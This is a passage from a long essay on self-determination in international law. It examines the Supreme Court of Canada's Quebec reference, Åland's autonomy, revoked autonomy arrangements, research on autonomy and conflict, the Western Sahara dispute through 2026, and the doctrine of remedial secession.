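| 154 | It lacks "any meaningful exercise" of self-determination within the state | "Possibly" |

A lawyer who quotes only paragraph 138 can present remedial secession as something the Supreme Court of Canada accepted. A cautious reader might treat the words "at best" in that paragraph as a hedge, but the judges then say that the people has a right to external self-determination in all three situations they list. The paragraph also seems to set a lower threshold than total frustration of self-determination, because a group can lack meaningful access to the central government while still running its own schools and local councils.

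Paragraph 138 is best read as a loose summary. Three paragraphs earlier, the judges had written that they did not need to decide whether the third case was law, and they restored that doubt in their final conclusions with the word "possibly". The summary is also careless in giving the colonial right to "former colonies", which would already have left.

There is also disagreement about why any people may leave a state. At paragraph 131 the judges quoted Cassese, who held that international law had given external self-determination to only two classes of people, those under colonial rule and those under foreign occupation. He reasoned that their territory was distinct from the ruling power's, so independence restored their own territorial integrity. That reasoning doesn't extend to a province, which is part of its state's territory however badly the state treats it.

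The judges gave a different explanation, that all three kinds of people have lost the ability to exercise self-determination internally. This covers the mistreated province but fits colonies awkwardly, because under the UN's 1960 resolutions a colonial people could choose independence without first showing that its rulers had excluded it from government. The province's case follows easily from the two clear ones if blocked participation explains them, but not if territory does.

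### Counting prime ministers

The judges could leave all this open because they thought Quebec clearly fell outside the third case. Most of their evidence came from Joli-Coeur's written argument, which they quoted at paragraph 135. He wrote that Quebecers had suffered no attacks on their physical existence and no massive violation of their rights. A Quebecer had been prime minister of Canada for close to 40 of the previous 50 years, and Quebecers had at various times held all the most important cabinet posts. The chief justice, two other members of the Court, the head of the armed forces and the ambassador to the United States were all from Quebec at the time. So was the UN's deputy secretary-general, though that office is not part of Canada's government.

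At paragraph 136, the judges concluded that it was not plausible to say Quebec's population lacked access to government. They added that its residents freely made political choices, pursued their development within Quebec, across Canada and abroad, and were equitably represented in the legislature, the executive and the courts.

One could test whether a people governs itself by the offices its members hold, its influence on what the government does, or its consent to the arrangement. The judges tested mainly for offices. They presented no evidence about how often federal laws or budgets matched what most Quebec voters wanted. Quebecers could have held every office the judges listed even if Parliament had rejected every measure Quebec's voters favoured. The judges' remarks about free political choice and development within Quebec are also relevant, because a people that can pursue its aims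 through its own province needs less from the federal government. But the judges did not examine which powers the province had, or whether these were enough.

The Court's test did not require Quebecers to consent to being part of Canada. Rather than rely on the No majority of 1995, the judges assumed, as they restated at paragraph 154, that Quebecers had clearly voted to secede on a clear question. They concluded that even then Quebec would have no right under international law to secede unilaterally. A people can therefore have full internal self-determination, in the Court's sense, inside a state that most of its members want to leave.

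A Quebecer could be prime minister without having the consent of Quebec's government for what he did. Pierre Trudeau, a Quebecer, was prime minister for more than fifteen of the years in Joli-Coeur's count. In 1982 he brought a new constitutional settlement into force over the objection of Quebec's provincial government, which refused to sign it. He governed on behalf of a national party and opposed the provincial government's view of Quebec's place in Canada. Between 1993 and 1997 the official opposition in Ottawa was the Bloc Québécois, a party that wanted Quebec to become independent. Its leaders' position demonstrated real political freedom, since a state that excluded Quebecers would hardly have let them hold it, but it gave them no power to bring about independence.

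There are still good reasons to test for access. Judges can check who holds office more easily than they can measure influence, and a people that loses many votes may hold views that most of the country rejects. A test of consent would let any people create a right to leave by voting for one, which would abolish the distinction between internal and external self-determination. But a government can pass a test based on who holds office by promoting a few agreeable members of a people. Quebec's representation went well beyond that, so the judges did not have to decide how much access would be too little.

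### Why failed reform was not denial

The strongest evidence on Quebec's side was the failure of constitutional reform. After Quebec's government refused to sign the 1982 settlement, Canadian leaders twice tried to win its agreement. The Meech Lake Accord, which would have recognised Quebec as a distinct society, collapsed in 1990 when two other provinces did not ratify it. Voters rejected the Charlottetown Accord, a broader package, in a 1992 referendum. *Self-determination—Canada—Quebec—right to secede under constitutional law* (Toope, 1999) lists earlier references in which governments asked the same Court whether Ottawa could proceed without Quebec's consent and whether Quebec had a veto over fundamental constitutional change. The Court held in 1982 that Quebec had no veto.

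At paragraph 137 the judges called the continuing failure to agree on constitutional amendments "a matter of concern" but held that it did not amount to a denial of self-determination. They had to judge Quebec's position by the constitutional arrangements then in force, and they could not find that those arrangements put Quebecers at the kind of disadvantage that international law addresses. On this view, a people has a right to take part in government and to develop, but not to any particular constitution. The failure to agree had not reduced Quebec's existing access to government.

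The reasoning makes sense because, if failed talks created a right to leave, a provincial government that wanted independence could demand terms it knew others would refuse, and other provinces would hesitate to open talks. The history of the accords is also mixed. Other provinces did block Meech Lake, which Quebec's legislature had ratified, but most Quebec voters opposed Charlottetown themselves, so its defeat can hardly count as something the rest of Canada did to them.

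A Quebec nationalist could reply that the arrangements in force included the 1982 constitutional settlement, to which Quebec's government objected. Treating that settlement as the baseline assumes that a people can have its constitution changed without its agreement and still be self-determining. The best answer is that Quebecers were also represented in the federal parliament, where the party that carried the settlement through held nearly all of Quebec's seats. Their representation in the decision doesn't show that they accepted it as a people, but a test of access doesn't require that they did.

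### Custom, neutrality and the peoples within Quebec

Toope finds it ironic that the judges stressed unwritten convention in interpreting Canada's constitution but ignored custom in international law. They relied on treaties, declarations and scholars, and did not examine what governments had done when provinces tried to leave. This omission probably made no difference for Quebec, because James Crawford, an Australian international lawyer who gave expert evidence for the federal side, had surveyed the practice since 1945 and found governments extremely reluctant to accept secession against a state's will. The omission is more serious for the third case, because the judges said it was unclear whether remedial secession was established law without looking at practice that could have helped settle the question.

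Toope also disputes the judges' remark that legal norms guide the recognition of new states, because he regards recognition as a political decision. Even if he is right, his objection concerns whether a secession would succeed, while the judges addressed whether Quebec had a right to attempt it.

The Quebec government's complaint about bias is harder to dismiss. The judges replied at paragraph 109 that they were advising on the future of the Canadian federation, not arbitrating between states. That explains why they could answer the question but doesn't make them neutral about it. Better evidence of fairness is that Joli-Coeur, the lawyer who argued for secession, supplied the list of offices and agreed that Quebecers were not oppressed. But as Toope points out, Joli-Coeur did not represent Quebec. A lawyer for its elected government might have contested the point, or argued that the events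 of 1982 mattered more than where prime ministers were born. Quebec's government gave up that chance by not taking part, so it can't blame the Court alone for the missing arguments.

The Macdonald-Laurier Institute's *Secession and the Virtues of Clarity* recommends the opinion to other countries as a guide to when and how new borders could justly be drawn. The opinion is useful to a democracy whose province is free and well represented, but much less useful to a people that its government partly excludes. The judges did not decide whether such a people may secede or how severe the exclusion must be.

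The Grand Council of the Crees and the Makivik Corporation, which represents Inuit in northern Quebec, both took part in the case. At paragraph 139 the judges acknowledged the importance of the arguments about Indigenous rights and northern lands, but found it unnecessary to explore them because Quebec had no right to take those lands out of Canada unilaterally.

That disposed of the claim against Quebec, but a Cree lawyer could have asked the same question about Canada. The evidence about Quebecers would not have answered it. If the Crees are a people, as the Court's broad definition allows, their access to government depends on their own voters and office-holders, not on the number of prime ministers from Quebec. Most First Nations people living on reserves could not vote in federal elections until 1960, well within the 50 years that Joli-Coeur counted.

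## What a people receives in place of exit: representation and autonomy

The clearest thing a state owes a people with no right to leave is the right to vote, which most First Nations people on reserves lacked until 1960. Article 25 of the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives every citizen the right to take part in public affairs, to vote and stand in genuine elections on equal terms, and to enter the public service on equal terms. A state may not withhold these rights on grounds such as race, language, religion, political opinion or national origin.

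In 1996 CERD, the UN committee that monitors the 1965 convention against racial discrimination, linked the internal aspect of self-determination to each citizen's right to take part in public affairs at any level. In its General Recommendation 21 it described that aspect as the right of all peoples to pursue their development without outside interference, and concluded that a government must represent everyone in the country, whatever their "race, colour, descent or national or ethnic origin". This list covers ethnic groups, which the 1970 safeguard clause does not mention, but omits creed and language. A linguistic minority barred from office would therefore have to show that it was excluded because of its ethnic origin, or rely on the Covenant. The committee added that international law recognises no general right of peoples to declare secession unilaterally. Its recommendation is an interpretation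 of the convention and does not by itself bind states.

Article 25 protects citizens as individuals, which limits what a people can get from it. In the 1980s Canada's leaders held conferences on Aboriginal rights and the constitution, and invited four national Indigenous organisations. Leaders of the Mi'kmaq, who wanted their own seat, complained to the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant. The Committee ruled in *Marshall v. Canada* (1991) that an affected group has no unconditional right to choose how it takes part in public affairs. It had already decided that individuals could not use its complaints procedure to enforce Article 1, on self-determination. A Mi'kmaq voter struck off the electoral roll therefore has a remedy, but the Mi'kmaq as a people have none when other Canadians outvote them.

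A state can reserve offices for particular peoples, but this may breach the equal rights of everyone else. Bosnia and Herzegovina's constitution, part of the 1995 peace settlement, reserves the three seats of its presidency for a Bosniak, a Croat and a Serb, so Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, could not stand. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights held that their exclusion was discriminatory. States may therefore guarantee peoples a share in government only within limits set by the requirement of equal access.

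### Whether a state owes autonomy or may merely offer it

Equal votes give little influence to a people of thirty thousand in a country of more than five million. Autonomy would help such a people more, and the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) comes closest to promising it. Article 3 repeats the Covenants' sentence on self-determination, naming Indigenous peoples as the holders of the right. Article 4 gives them a right to "autonomy or self-government in matters relating to their internal and local affairs" and to the means to finance it (reprinted in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Native Title Report 2009*). Article 5 protects their own institutions and their right to take part in the life of the state if they choose.

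Article 3, read alone, could include independence. But Article 46(1), discussed earlier, rules out using the Declaration as permission to break up a state, which leaves the autonomy described in Article 4. Governments adopted the Declaration with these limits by 144 votes to 4. The four opponents, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, all endorsed it later. The Declaration is not a treaty, but it says that Indigenous peoples have a *right* to autonomy, which governments have been careful not to say about anyone else.

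CERD's recommendation asks governments only to "consider", "where appropriate", giving members of ethnic or linguistic groups the right to engage in activities that help preserve their identity. In 1990 the states of the Helsinki process called local or autonomous administrations one possible means of protecting minorities. In 1993 the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly proposed a right to autonomous authorities in regions where a minority is the majority, but governments declined to turn the proposal into a treaty. Hungary and Romania included it in their 1996 treaty, with a note that it did not oblige either of them to grant territorial autonomy on ethnic grounds. The note removed most of what Hungarians in Transylvania had hoped to get from the proposal.

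Lawyers who think that states owe autonomy more widely have a decent argument. The right is meant to let a people pursue its own development, and a people that always loses national votes on schools and language cannot do so unless it decides those matters itself. But a scattered people has no territory to govern, and a state can sometimes meet the need with language rights or separate school boards. Autonomy also creates new minorities within a province, who may trust the provincial majority less than the national one.

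The law currently seems to require that a people be able to develop in practice within the state, and to let the government choose the means. Indigenous peoples have a stronger claim to autonomy, and so do communities whose autonomy rests on a specific international settlement. Governments have not accepted clearly enough, for it to count as customary international law, that autonomy is obligatory wherever nothing else would make such development possible, though one could argue for this principle and it is a sensible one.

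### Åland's autonomy at work

An autonomous territory needs a list of powers, money that the centre cannot withhold at will, some influence over central decisions that affect it, a body to settle disputes, and protection against repeal of its autonomy. Åland, an archipelago between Finland and Sweden with about thirty thousand mostly Swedish-speaking inhabitants, has all five to some degree. The League of Nations left it with Finland in 1921, on condition that Finland protect its language and self-government.

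The Finnish parliament passed the first Autonomy Act for Åland in 1920, and the islanders elected their own parliament, the Lagting, in 1922. The present *Act on the Autonomy of Åland* (Finlex, 1991) took effect on 1 January 1993, after the Lagting had consented to it.

The Act divides subjects between Finland's parliament and Åland's, the Lagting. The Åland Islands Peace Institute's *Legislative division* lists education, culture, policing, health care, social legislation, the postal service, local government, the promotion of industry, and radio and television among the Lagting's subjects. Finland keeps foreign relations, customs, currency, the courts, criminal law, labour law and most civil law. The Lagting's powers are exclusive, so a Finnish law on primary schools has no force in Åland. World Autonomies, a reference work on self-governing territories, notes that Finland is otherwise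 a unitary state and that its municipalities and regions have no such exclusive power to legislate.

Åland depends on Finland for most of its money. The state collects the main taxes on the islands and returns a sum set by a formula in the Autonomy Act. In 1993 the formula gave Åland 0.45 per cent of state revenue, excluding borrowing, and the Lagting could spend it as it chose. Because the formula is in the Act, a finance minister cannot simply cut the grant in the next budget, and this protection matters more than the rate.

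Åland has little influence in Helsinki, where it elects one of the Finnish parliament's 200 members. A court that counted the national offices Ålanders hold, as the Supreme Court of Canada did for Quebecers, would find almost none. Åland has vetoes instead. If a treaty touches the powers of the Lagting, Åland's parliament, those provisions apply on the islands only with the Lagting's consent. The president appoints the state's governor in Åland after agreeing on a name with the Lagting's speaker. If they cannot agree, the president must choose from five candidates whom the Lagting nominates.

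Disputes over new laws follow a fixed procedure:

1. The Lagting adopts an act and sends it to Finland's Ministry of Justice.
2. The Åland Delegation, a joint body with two members from each side and normally the governor in the chair, gives an opinion on whether the act stays within the Lagting's powers.
3. If there is doubt, the president asks the Supreme Court for its opinion.
4. The president may annul all or part of the act within four months, but only because the Lagting has exceeded its powers or because the act affects the security of the state.

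The president cannot annul an Åland act because it is unwise, expensive or unpopular in Helsinki. But the president and the Supreme Court are both Finnish state institutions, and Åland has equal representation only in the Åland Delegation, which is advisory.

Protection against repeal is the strongest part of Åland's arrangement. To change the Autonomy Act, the Finnish parliament has to use the procedure for amending the constitution, and the Lagting has to approve the same text by two thirds of the votes cast. The Finnish parliament therefore cannot lawfully abolish Åland's autonomy alone, however large the majority. An ordinary province in a unitary state is protected, at best, only by the procedure for amending the constitution.

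Åland's autonomy also limits the rights of other Finns. Only people with a local status called right of domicile can vote for the Lagting or own land without a special permit. A Finnish citizen who moves to Åland from Turku normally has to live there for five years and know enough Swedish to acquire this status. Without such a rule, migration might soon make Swedish speakers a minority in their own parliament, but the rule also denies some Finnish citizens an equal vote where they live. A people's autonomy can therefore conflict with the principle of equal rights that supports its own claim to representation.

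Autonomy can also shrink without any repeal, and a veto over changes to the autonomy statute gives little protection when the power to decide moves to a higher level. Since Finland and Åland joined the European Union in 1995, the EU has made law on subjects that the Autonomy Act gives to the Lagting. In 2005 the EU's Court of Justice found Finland in breach of the directive on wild birds because Åland allowed spring hunting of sea ducks, an old local practice. The Lagting had power over hunting, but Åland had no vote in the Council that made the rule and could defend itself in court only through Finland.

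In June 2026 a working group proposed a new Autonomy Act that would partly address this. The act, set out in Oikeusministeriö's *Ahvenanmaan itsehallintolain uudistaminen* (2026), the group's report to Finland's Ministry of Justice, would give Åland more influence on how Finland prepares for decisions in EU institutions, and wider powers concerning international obligations. It would keep the present division of subjects and the grounds for the president's veto, but change the veto procedure. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Health attached a dissent. Åland has renegotiated its autonomy peacefully for more than a century, though few autonomous territories are as small or have a friendly neighbouring state so interested in them.

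### When the centre takes autonomy back

The legal protections of Åland's autonomy work because Finnish governments obey them. Other central governments have revoked autonomy that had strong protection on paper.

| Territory | Protection on paper | Who revoked it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eritrea, 1962 | A UN resolution of 1950 that joined it to Ethiopia as an autonomous unit | Emperor Haile Selassie's government, after pressing the Eritrean assembly to vote for union | War until 1991, independence in 1993 |
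| Southern Sudan, 1983 | The 1972 peace agreement, which required the consent of southern voters to major changes | President Jaafar Nimeiri, who split the region in three by decree | War until 2005, independence in 2011 |
| Kosovo, 1989 | The Yugoslav constitution of 1974 | Serbia's parliament, after Kosovo's assembly consented with armoured vehicles in the streets | Years of mostly peaceful resistance, war in 1998–99, then UN administration |

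Two of these governments obtained a vote from the territory's own assembly. A requirement of local consent, which is Åland's best protection, therefore protects a territory only to the extent that the people who give consent are free to refuse. The 1972 settlement required three quarters of the national assembly and two thirds of southern voters to approve such a change, but Nimeiri held neither vote.

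Outside guarantees did not help much either. The UN's commissioner in Eritrea had advised that the General Assembly could take up the matter again if either side broke the federal arrangement, but the Assembly did nothing when Ethiopia abolished the federation.

Revocation alone does not explain these wars. Eritrean rebels began fighting in September 1961, a year before the federation formally ended, though Ethiopia had been dismantling it for most of the previous decade. Southern soldiers mutinied at Bor in May 1983, a few weeks before Nimeiri's decree. Kosovo's leaders avoided war for most of the decade after revocation. In Catalonia, no war followed the suspension of self-government. Spain dismissed the Catalan government and took direct control of the region in October 2017, after that government had declared independence. It used a constitutional procedure with a limited purpose, Catalans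 elected a new parliament within two months, and Spain restored self-government the following year.

### What the numbers show about autonomy and conflict

Political scientists have studied whether such cases are typical. In *Territorial Autonomy in the Shadow of Conflict* (2015), Lars-Erik Cederman, Simon Hug, Andreas Schädel and Julian Wucherpfennig compared ethnic groups around the world since the Second World War to see whether those with territorial autonomy were less likely to enter armed conflict with the government. They distinguished groups that had already fought from groups that had not.

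Among groups with no history of conflict, autonomy was associated with a significantly lower risk of war. After a conflict, autonomy alone did not reliably reduce that risk, though it still helped when the group also shared power in the central government. The paper's subtitle, *Too Little, Too Late?*, fits southern Sudan, which received autonomy after seventeen years of war and had little power in Khartoum. The finding also bears on whether a state may offer representation or autonomy as alternatives, since either one alone may be inadequate for a people that has already fought its government.

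Comparisons like this are hard to interpret because governments do not grant autonomy at random. If they grant it mainly to groups that are already threatening rebellion, autonomous groups will look prone to rebel even if autonomy makes them less likely to. France relied much less on decentralised government in its colonies than Britain did, so which of them ruled a former colony should affect whether its groups have autonomy today. Cederman and his co-authors used this difference to correct for the problem, assuming that the colonial ruler affects conflict mainly through autonomy. Their estimates then became more favourable to autonomy, so the simple comparison had probably understated its benefit.

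The assumption is open to question because French and British rule also differed in schooling, law and the treatment of local chiefs, any of which could affect later conflict. The method also covers only former colonies, so it reveals little about Spain or Canada.

In *Lost Autonomy, Nationalism and Separatism* (2015), David Siroky and John Cuffe thought that earlier researchers had obtained mixed results because they did not distinguish groups that had never had autonomy from groups that had lost it. Siroky and Cuffe classified 324 groups in more than 100 countries between 1960 and 2000 as autonomous, never autonomous or formerly autonomous, and found a strong association between lost autonomy and separatism.

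Their explanation is that a formerly autonomous group has both a grievance and the means to act on it, because it once had its own leaders, offices and organisations. A group that never governed itself often lacks the means, and one that still governs itself has less reason to leave. Revocation also makes the government's next offer hard to believe. After 1983, a southern Sudanese negotiator would have had little reason to trust another statute that the president could revoke.

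Most separatist wars begin as peaceful campaigns, so Micha Germann and Nicholas Sambanis studied both stages in *Political Exclusion, Lost Autonomy, and Escalating Conflict over Self-Determination* (2021). They examined which groups made nonviolent separatist claims, and then which of those claims escalated to war. They concluded that exclusion from central government and loss of autonomy matter to different degrees at the two stages. Counting only civil wars would therefore miss some effects of revoking autonomy, because a people can campaign for independence for decades without taking up arms.

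Cederman, Hug and Wucherpfennig addressed the selection problem again in their book *Sharing Power, Securing Peace?* (2022), and again favoured sharing power, both territorially and at the centre. None of this work settles the question of cause. Cause is especially hard to establish for lost autonomy, because governments tend to revoke autonomy when they already fear that a territory will leave. Serbia's leaders, for example, did not choose Kosovo at random. Some of the association between revocation and separatism must therefore arise because expected separatism leads to revocation, and the two effects are hard to separate in the data. Revocations are also rare and tend to cluster, with several during the collapse of Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union, when much else was going wrong.

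These researchers also measured conflict and separatist claims, not self-determination. A people may stay quiet because it governs itself well, or because the state would crush any protest. The studies give governments a good practical reason to grant autonomy early and not to withdraw it, but they cannot show whether an autonomous people has received what it is owed.

### Western Sahara, where the people may choose independence

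In the disputes so far, the peoples' right to leave is doubtful or absent. The UN recognises the people of Western Sahara as entitled to choose independence, but Morocco offers them autonomy. The territory has about 612,000 inhabitants and has been on the UN's list of Non-Self-Governing Territories since 1963 (United Nations, 2026). Spain, the colonial power, left in 1976 after transferring the administration to Morocco and Mauritania, and Mauritania gave up its claim in 1979. Morocco now controls most of the territory. The Polisario Front, a Sahrawi independence movement backed by Algeria, has fought Morocco for it.

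In 1975 the International Court of Justice found that some tribes in Western Sahara had owed allegiance to Morocco's sultan, but that Morocco had no tie of sovereignty to the territory that would limit its people's self-determination. Using territorial integrity as an argument against independence is therefore circular, because it assumes that the territory is already Moroccan, which is the question in dispute.

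Morocco and Polisario accepted a settlement plan in 1988, and a UN mission, MINURSO, arrived in 1991 to monitor a ceasefire and prepare a referendum on independence or integration with Morocco. The referendum never took place, largely because the two sides disagreed on who could vote. In 2007 Morocco proposed autonomy under its sovereignty instead.

On 31 October 2025 the UN Security Council moved towards Morocco's position. *Resolution 2797 (2025)* calls for talks "taking as basis Morocco's Autonomy Proposal" and says genuine autonomy "could represent a most feasible outcome". It also requires a solution that both sides accept and that provides for the self-determination of the people of Western Sahara. The resolution is weaker than some accounts suggest, because "could" and "a" leave room for other outcomes and the Council did not recognise Moroccan sovereignty. But the Council asked the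 parties to negotiate without preconditions while choosing one side's plan as the starting point, and it is hard to see how Polisario could regard that as anything but a precondition.

The states that supported the resolution disagreed about what it meant. Eleven members voted for it, and China, Pakistan and Russia abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Resolution 2797 (2025)* (2025). The American delegate called Morocco's plan the only basis for a solution, while the Danish delegate said Denmark's vote in favour did not recognise Moroccan sovereignty. Algeria did not take part in the vote, and its delegate objected that the text departed from UN doctrine on decolonisation, favoured one option over the others and ignored Polisario's proposals.

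Morocco treats the resolution as having largely settled the matter. Its UN ambassador, Omar Hilale, called it a "political verdict" in June 2026 (Kasraoui, 2026, *Resolution 2797 is a ‘Political Verdict’ to Resolve the Western Sahara Dispute*). On this view, autonomy is how the Sahrawis will exercise self-determination, and the talks should work out the details.

Morocco presented a 40-page plan to Polisario, Algeria and Mauritania at a meeting in Madrid in February 2026. Assahifa's *U.S. Prioritizes Western Sahara Resolution*, citing The Times, describes a regional parliament, government and courts, while the Moroccan state keeps defence, foreign affairs, currency and nationality. This division of powers is similar to Åland's, and the main difference is how much control the centre keeps. The king would appoint the head of the regional government, whereas under the 2007 proposal the regional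 parliament would elect that person and the king would then formally invest them. Polisario's representatives regard the king's power of appointment as incompatible with self-determination.

According to The New Arab's *Morocco autonomy plan for Western Sahara unveiled after secret Madrid meeting* (2026), which relies on a Spanish outlet that saw the plan, the Moroccan state could also temporarily suspend regional powers if territorial integrity were seriously threatened. After a referendum of the entire Moroccan electorate, the statute would become part of Morocco's constitution, which would offer some protection against repeal. But if the national vote were the only one, voters in Casablanca and Marrakesh would decide the Sahrawis' status for them. In 2007 Morocco proposed a referendum of "the populations concerned".

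International law allows the Sahrawis to accept autonomy. Under the UN's 1960 and 1970 rules on colonial peoples, they must choose it freely and know the alternatives. Polisario's position since October 2025 is close to this. According to Security Council Report (2025), an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, Polisario's expanded proposal could accommodate something like Morocco's plan if the Sahrawis approved it in a referendum that also offered independence.

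The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, seems to have looked for a middle way in October 2026. No te olvides del Sahara Occidental's *Guterres plantea que el pueblo saharaui pueda aceptar o rechazar* (2026), an article on a pro-Sahrawi website that relays reporting by El País, describes his suggestion that the Sahrawis could accept or reject an autonomy statute without giving up self-determination. This is better than a vote by all Moroccans, but the Sahrawis still could not choose independence, and if they rejected autonomy, Morocco would remain in control. Polisario's leader, Brahim Ghali, replied in a letter on 23 October that autonomy could be a solution only if the Sahrawi people chose it. In the letter, printed in No te olvides del Sahara Occidental's *Ghali responde a Guterres y rechaza limitar la negociación del Sáhara Occidental* (2026), he also warns that Polisario will reconsider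 taking part at all if talks are restricted to autonomy.

Three rounds of talks in 2026 produced no agreement. *UN Chief Lauds Momentum Spurred by Autonomy Plan* (Boechat, 2026) cites press reports that the parties discussed a transitional council but could not agree on its membership and powers or on the international guarantees, which Polisario has reason to care about after what happened in Eritrea.

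The Security Council then failed to renew MINURSO's mandate. *UN Security Council may endorse the occupation of Western Sahara*, by the pro-Sahrawi group Western Sahara Resource Watch, says that an American draft would have made Morocco's plan the sole basis for talks. On 30 October that draft won eleven votes but Russia vetoed it, and a Russian draft for a simple one-year extension won only three (Xinhua, *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara*, 2026). The mandate expired the next day. Morocco welcomed the outcome and Polisario expressed concern (Reuters, *UN peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara ends after 35 years*, 2026). Guterres insisted that the mission's departure does not end the people's right to self-determination (allAfrica, *UN 'Stands Ready' to Keep Supporting Peace Efforts As Minurso Mission Ends*, 2026).

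On 10 November Polisario declared a general mobilisation, citing Moroccan troop movements, according to *Polisario Declares General Mobilisation* (Ncube, 2026). American diplomats have kept talking to all sides, and *Marruecos quiere cuestionar al Frente POLISARIO, pero Washington sigue hablando con él* (García, 2026) lists meetings with Morocco on 17 November, Algeria on 24 November and Polisario on 2 December. RTVE's *La ONU retira a sus últimos observadores del este del Sáhara Occidental* (2026) reports that by 3 December the last thirty UN military observers had left their five posts east of the sand wall that divides Western Sahara. The secretary-general still has an envoy for the territory, but the UN no longer has a mission there to organise the vote it promised in 1991.

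## When exclusion from government may open a right to leave

The people of Western Sahara may choose independence without first proving that Morocco has mistreated them. A people inside an existing state has no such right to rely on. Its best argument is remedial secession, the last-resort right to leave that the Supreme Court of Canada discussed in 1998 without deciding whether it is law. Lawyers who accept the doctrine usually set three conditions:

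1. The group is a people.
2. The state gravely denies it internal self-determination.
3. No other remedy is left, such as elections, courts, negotiation or the return of lost autonomy.

All the conditions for such a right are disputed. Torroja Mateu holds that no group smaller than a state's whole population can qualify as a people for this purpose, however badly its government treats it. Lawyers also disagree about how grave the denial of a share in government must be. It is unclear whether barring a people from parliament is enough if the government kills no one, or whether massacring a people is enough if its members sit in the cabinet.

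The condition about other remedies raises the question of whether the right survives if the government that committed the abuses falls and its elected successor offers generous autonomy. If the right exists to protect people from danger, it should lapse once the danger has passed, but if it exists because nobody can reasonably expect victims to trust that state again, it should survive. The philosopher Allen Buchanan defends a moral version of the doctrine, but a moral argument is not evidence that states have accepted a legal right.

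### Åland and the "last resort"

Lawyers usually trace the doctrine to the Åland Islands, which became autonomous within Finland after a failed attempt to join Sweden. In 1920 the Council of the League of Nations asked three jurists whether the dispute was a domestic matter for Finland. If it was, the Council could not recommend a solution. The jurists answered in the *Report of the International Committee of Jurists* (1920) that international law did not allow national groups to separate from a state "by the simple expression of a wish". They gave no opinion on what would follow from "a manifest and continued abuse of sovereign power" against part of a population.

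In that reservation, the jurists left open only whether abuse of a people would turn a domestic dispute into one the League could consider. Some later lawyers have treated it as a hint that an abused people may secede, but the League might have recommended better treatment and no change of borders. Neither Sweden nor Finland had alleged such abuse, and the jurists found the League competent because Finland had not yet been a settled state when the dispute began.

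The Council then appointed three rapporteurs to propose a solution. According to Aarhus University, Britain and France were unwilling to serve, so the members were a former Belgian foreign minister, a former Swiss president and a former American ambassador to Turkey. In their report to the League of Nations in April 1921, they called separation an exceptional solution and "a last resort when the State lacks either the will or the power" to provide just and effective guarantees. They thought that letting minorities leave because they wished to would bring anarchy to international life.

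They then applied this standard to Åland. When they asked the islanders' representatives about grievances against the Finnish administration before the war, they heard only minor complaints. They accepted that the Swedish language was in danger on the islands, but blamed circumstances rather than Finnish policy. They therefore advised leaving Åland with Finland, provided that Finland guaranteed Swedish schooling, local ownership of land and a five-year wait before newcomers could vote. If Finland refused, they would advise separation, based on a plebiscite of the islanders.

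The League of Nations rapporteurs on the Åland Islands came closer than any other international body to putting remedial secession into practice, and their threshold was low by later standards. Finland could have lost the islands for refusing to protect a language, even if it harmed no one physically. But the rapporteurs did not think they were enforcing a right. They wrote that self-determination was not properly a rule of international law, and they justified the possible plebiscite partly by the need for peace in the Baltic. They also weighed the wishes of the 25,000 islanders against those of roughly 350,000 Swedish speakers elsewhere in Finland, most of whom opposed separation. If the islanders had held a legal right to leave, the preferences of other Swedish speakers should not have counted against it.

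### Katanga and northern Cyprus

Katanga, a mineral-rich province of Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), tried to secede between 1960 and 1963. In 1992 Gerard Moke, president of the Katangese Peoples' Congress, asked the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights to recognise Katanga's independence and help remove Zaire from the province. The commission rejected the request in *Katangese Peoples' Congress v. Zaire* (1995). Moke had alleged no specific abuses beyond the denial of self-determination, so the commission had no evidence of oppression to assess.

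Supporters of remedial secession quote the commissioners' reasoning that, in "the absence of concrete evidence" of violations grave enough to call Zaire's territorial integrity into question, and of evidence that Katangese were denied participation in government, Katanga had to exercise self-determination in a way compatible with Zaire's integrity. Supporters infer that such evidence would have changed the result. Like the argument lawyers build on the safeguard clause, this one reasons from the opposite case, and a tribunal that rejects a claim for lack of evidence does not commit itself to accepting a claim that has it. Still, the commissioners had listed independence among the ways of exercising self-determination, and their mention of evidence of abuse suggests that enough of it could matter.

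In 2009, the commission treated its remark from the Katanga case as a test in *Gunme v. Cameroon*, a complaint by English-speaking Cameroonians. Claimants had to show both grave violations and a denial of participation in government. The commission found that Cameroon had violated several rights, but not in a way that met this test. A people in Africa can therefore try to meet the standard for remedial secession, though none has yet done so before the commission.

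The doctrine came up at the European Court of Human Rights in *Loizidou v. Turkey* (1996), a case about land. Titina Loizidou, a Greek Cypriot, had been unable to reach her property in northern Cyprus since Turkey's invasion in 1974. Turkey argued that the Turkish Republic of Northern Cyprus, declared in 1983, was a separate state that Turkish Cypriots had created by exercising self-determination. The Court did not rule on that claim, but it held by eleven votes to six that Turkey had violated Loizidou's property rights.

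Judge Luzius Wildhaber wrote in a concurring opinion, which Rolv Ryssdal, the Court's president, joined, that in recent years "a consensus has seemed to emerge" that peoples may exercise self-determination if a state consistently and flagrantly violates their human rights, or if they are unrepresented or massively under-represented in an undemocratic and discriminatory way. This version of the doctrine is broad, because either wrong is enough, but Wildhaber stated it cautiously. He wrote "seemed" and "if this description is correct", cited no state practice, and did not specify that the people's remedy would be a new state.

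He then used the doctrine to reject the Turkish Cypriot claim, reasoning that Northern Cyprus could not invoke self-determination while denying it to the Greek Cypriots who belonged there. This adds to the usual list the condition that a people leaving because of discrimination must not practise it in the territory it takes. The condition is sensible, since a secession nearly always creates new minorities, but it rests on the opinion of two judges out of seventeen.

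### Bangladesh

None of these bodies upheld a people's claim to leave, so the case for such a right depends heavily on what states have done. The strongest example is Bangladesh, which until 1971 was the eastern wing of Pakistan, separated from the western wing by about 1,600 kilometres of Indian territory.

In December 1970 the Awami League, which wanted extensive autonomy for East Pakistan, won all but two of the east's directly elected seats and with them a majority in Pakistan's national assembly. President Yahya Khan, a general from the west, postponed the assembly. Talks failed, and on 25 March 1971 the army attacked Dhaka, the eastern capital. Estimates of the number of civilians soldiers killed over the following months range from several hundred thousand to three million, and around ten million people fled to India.

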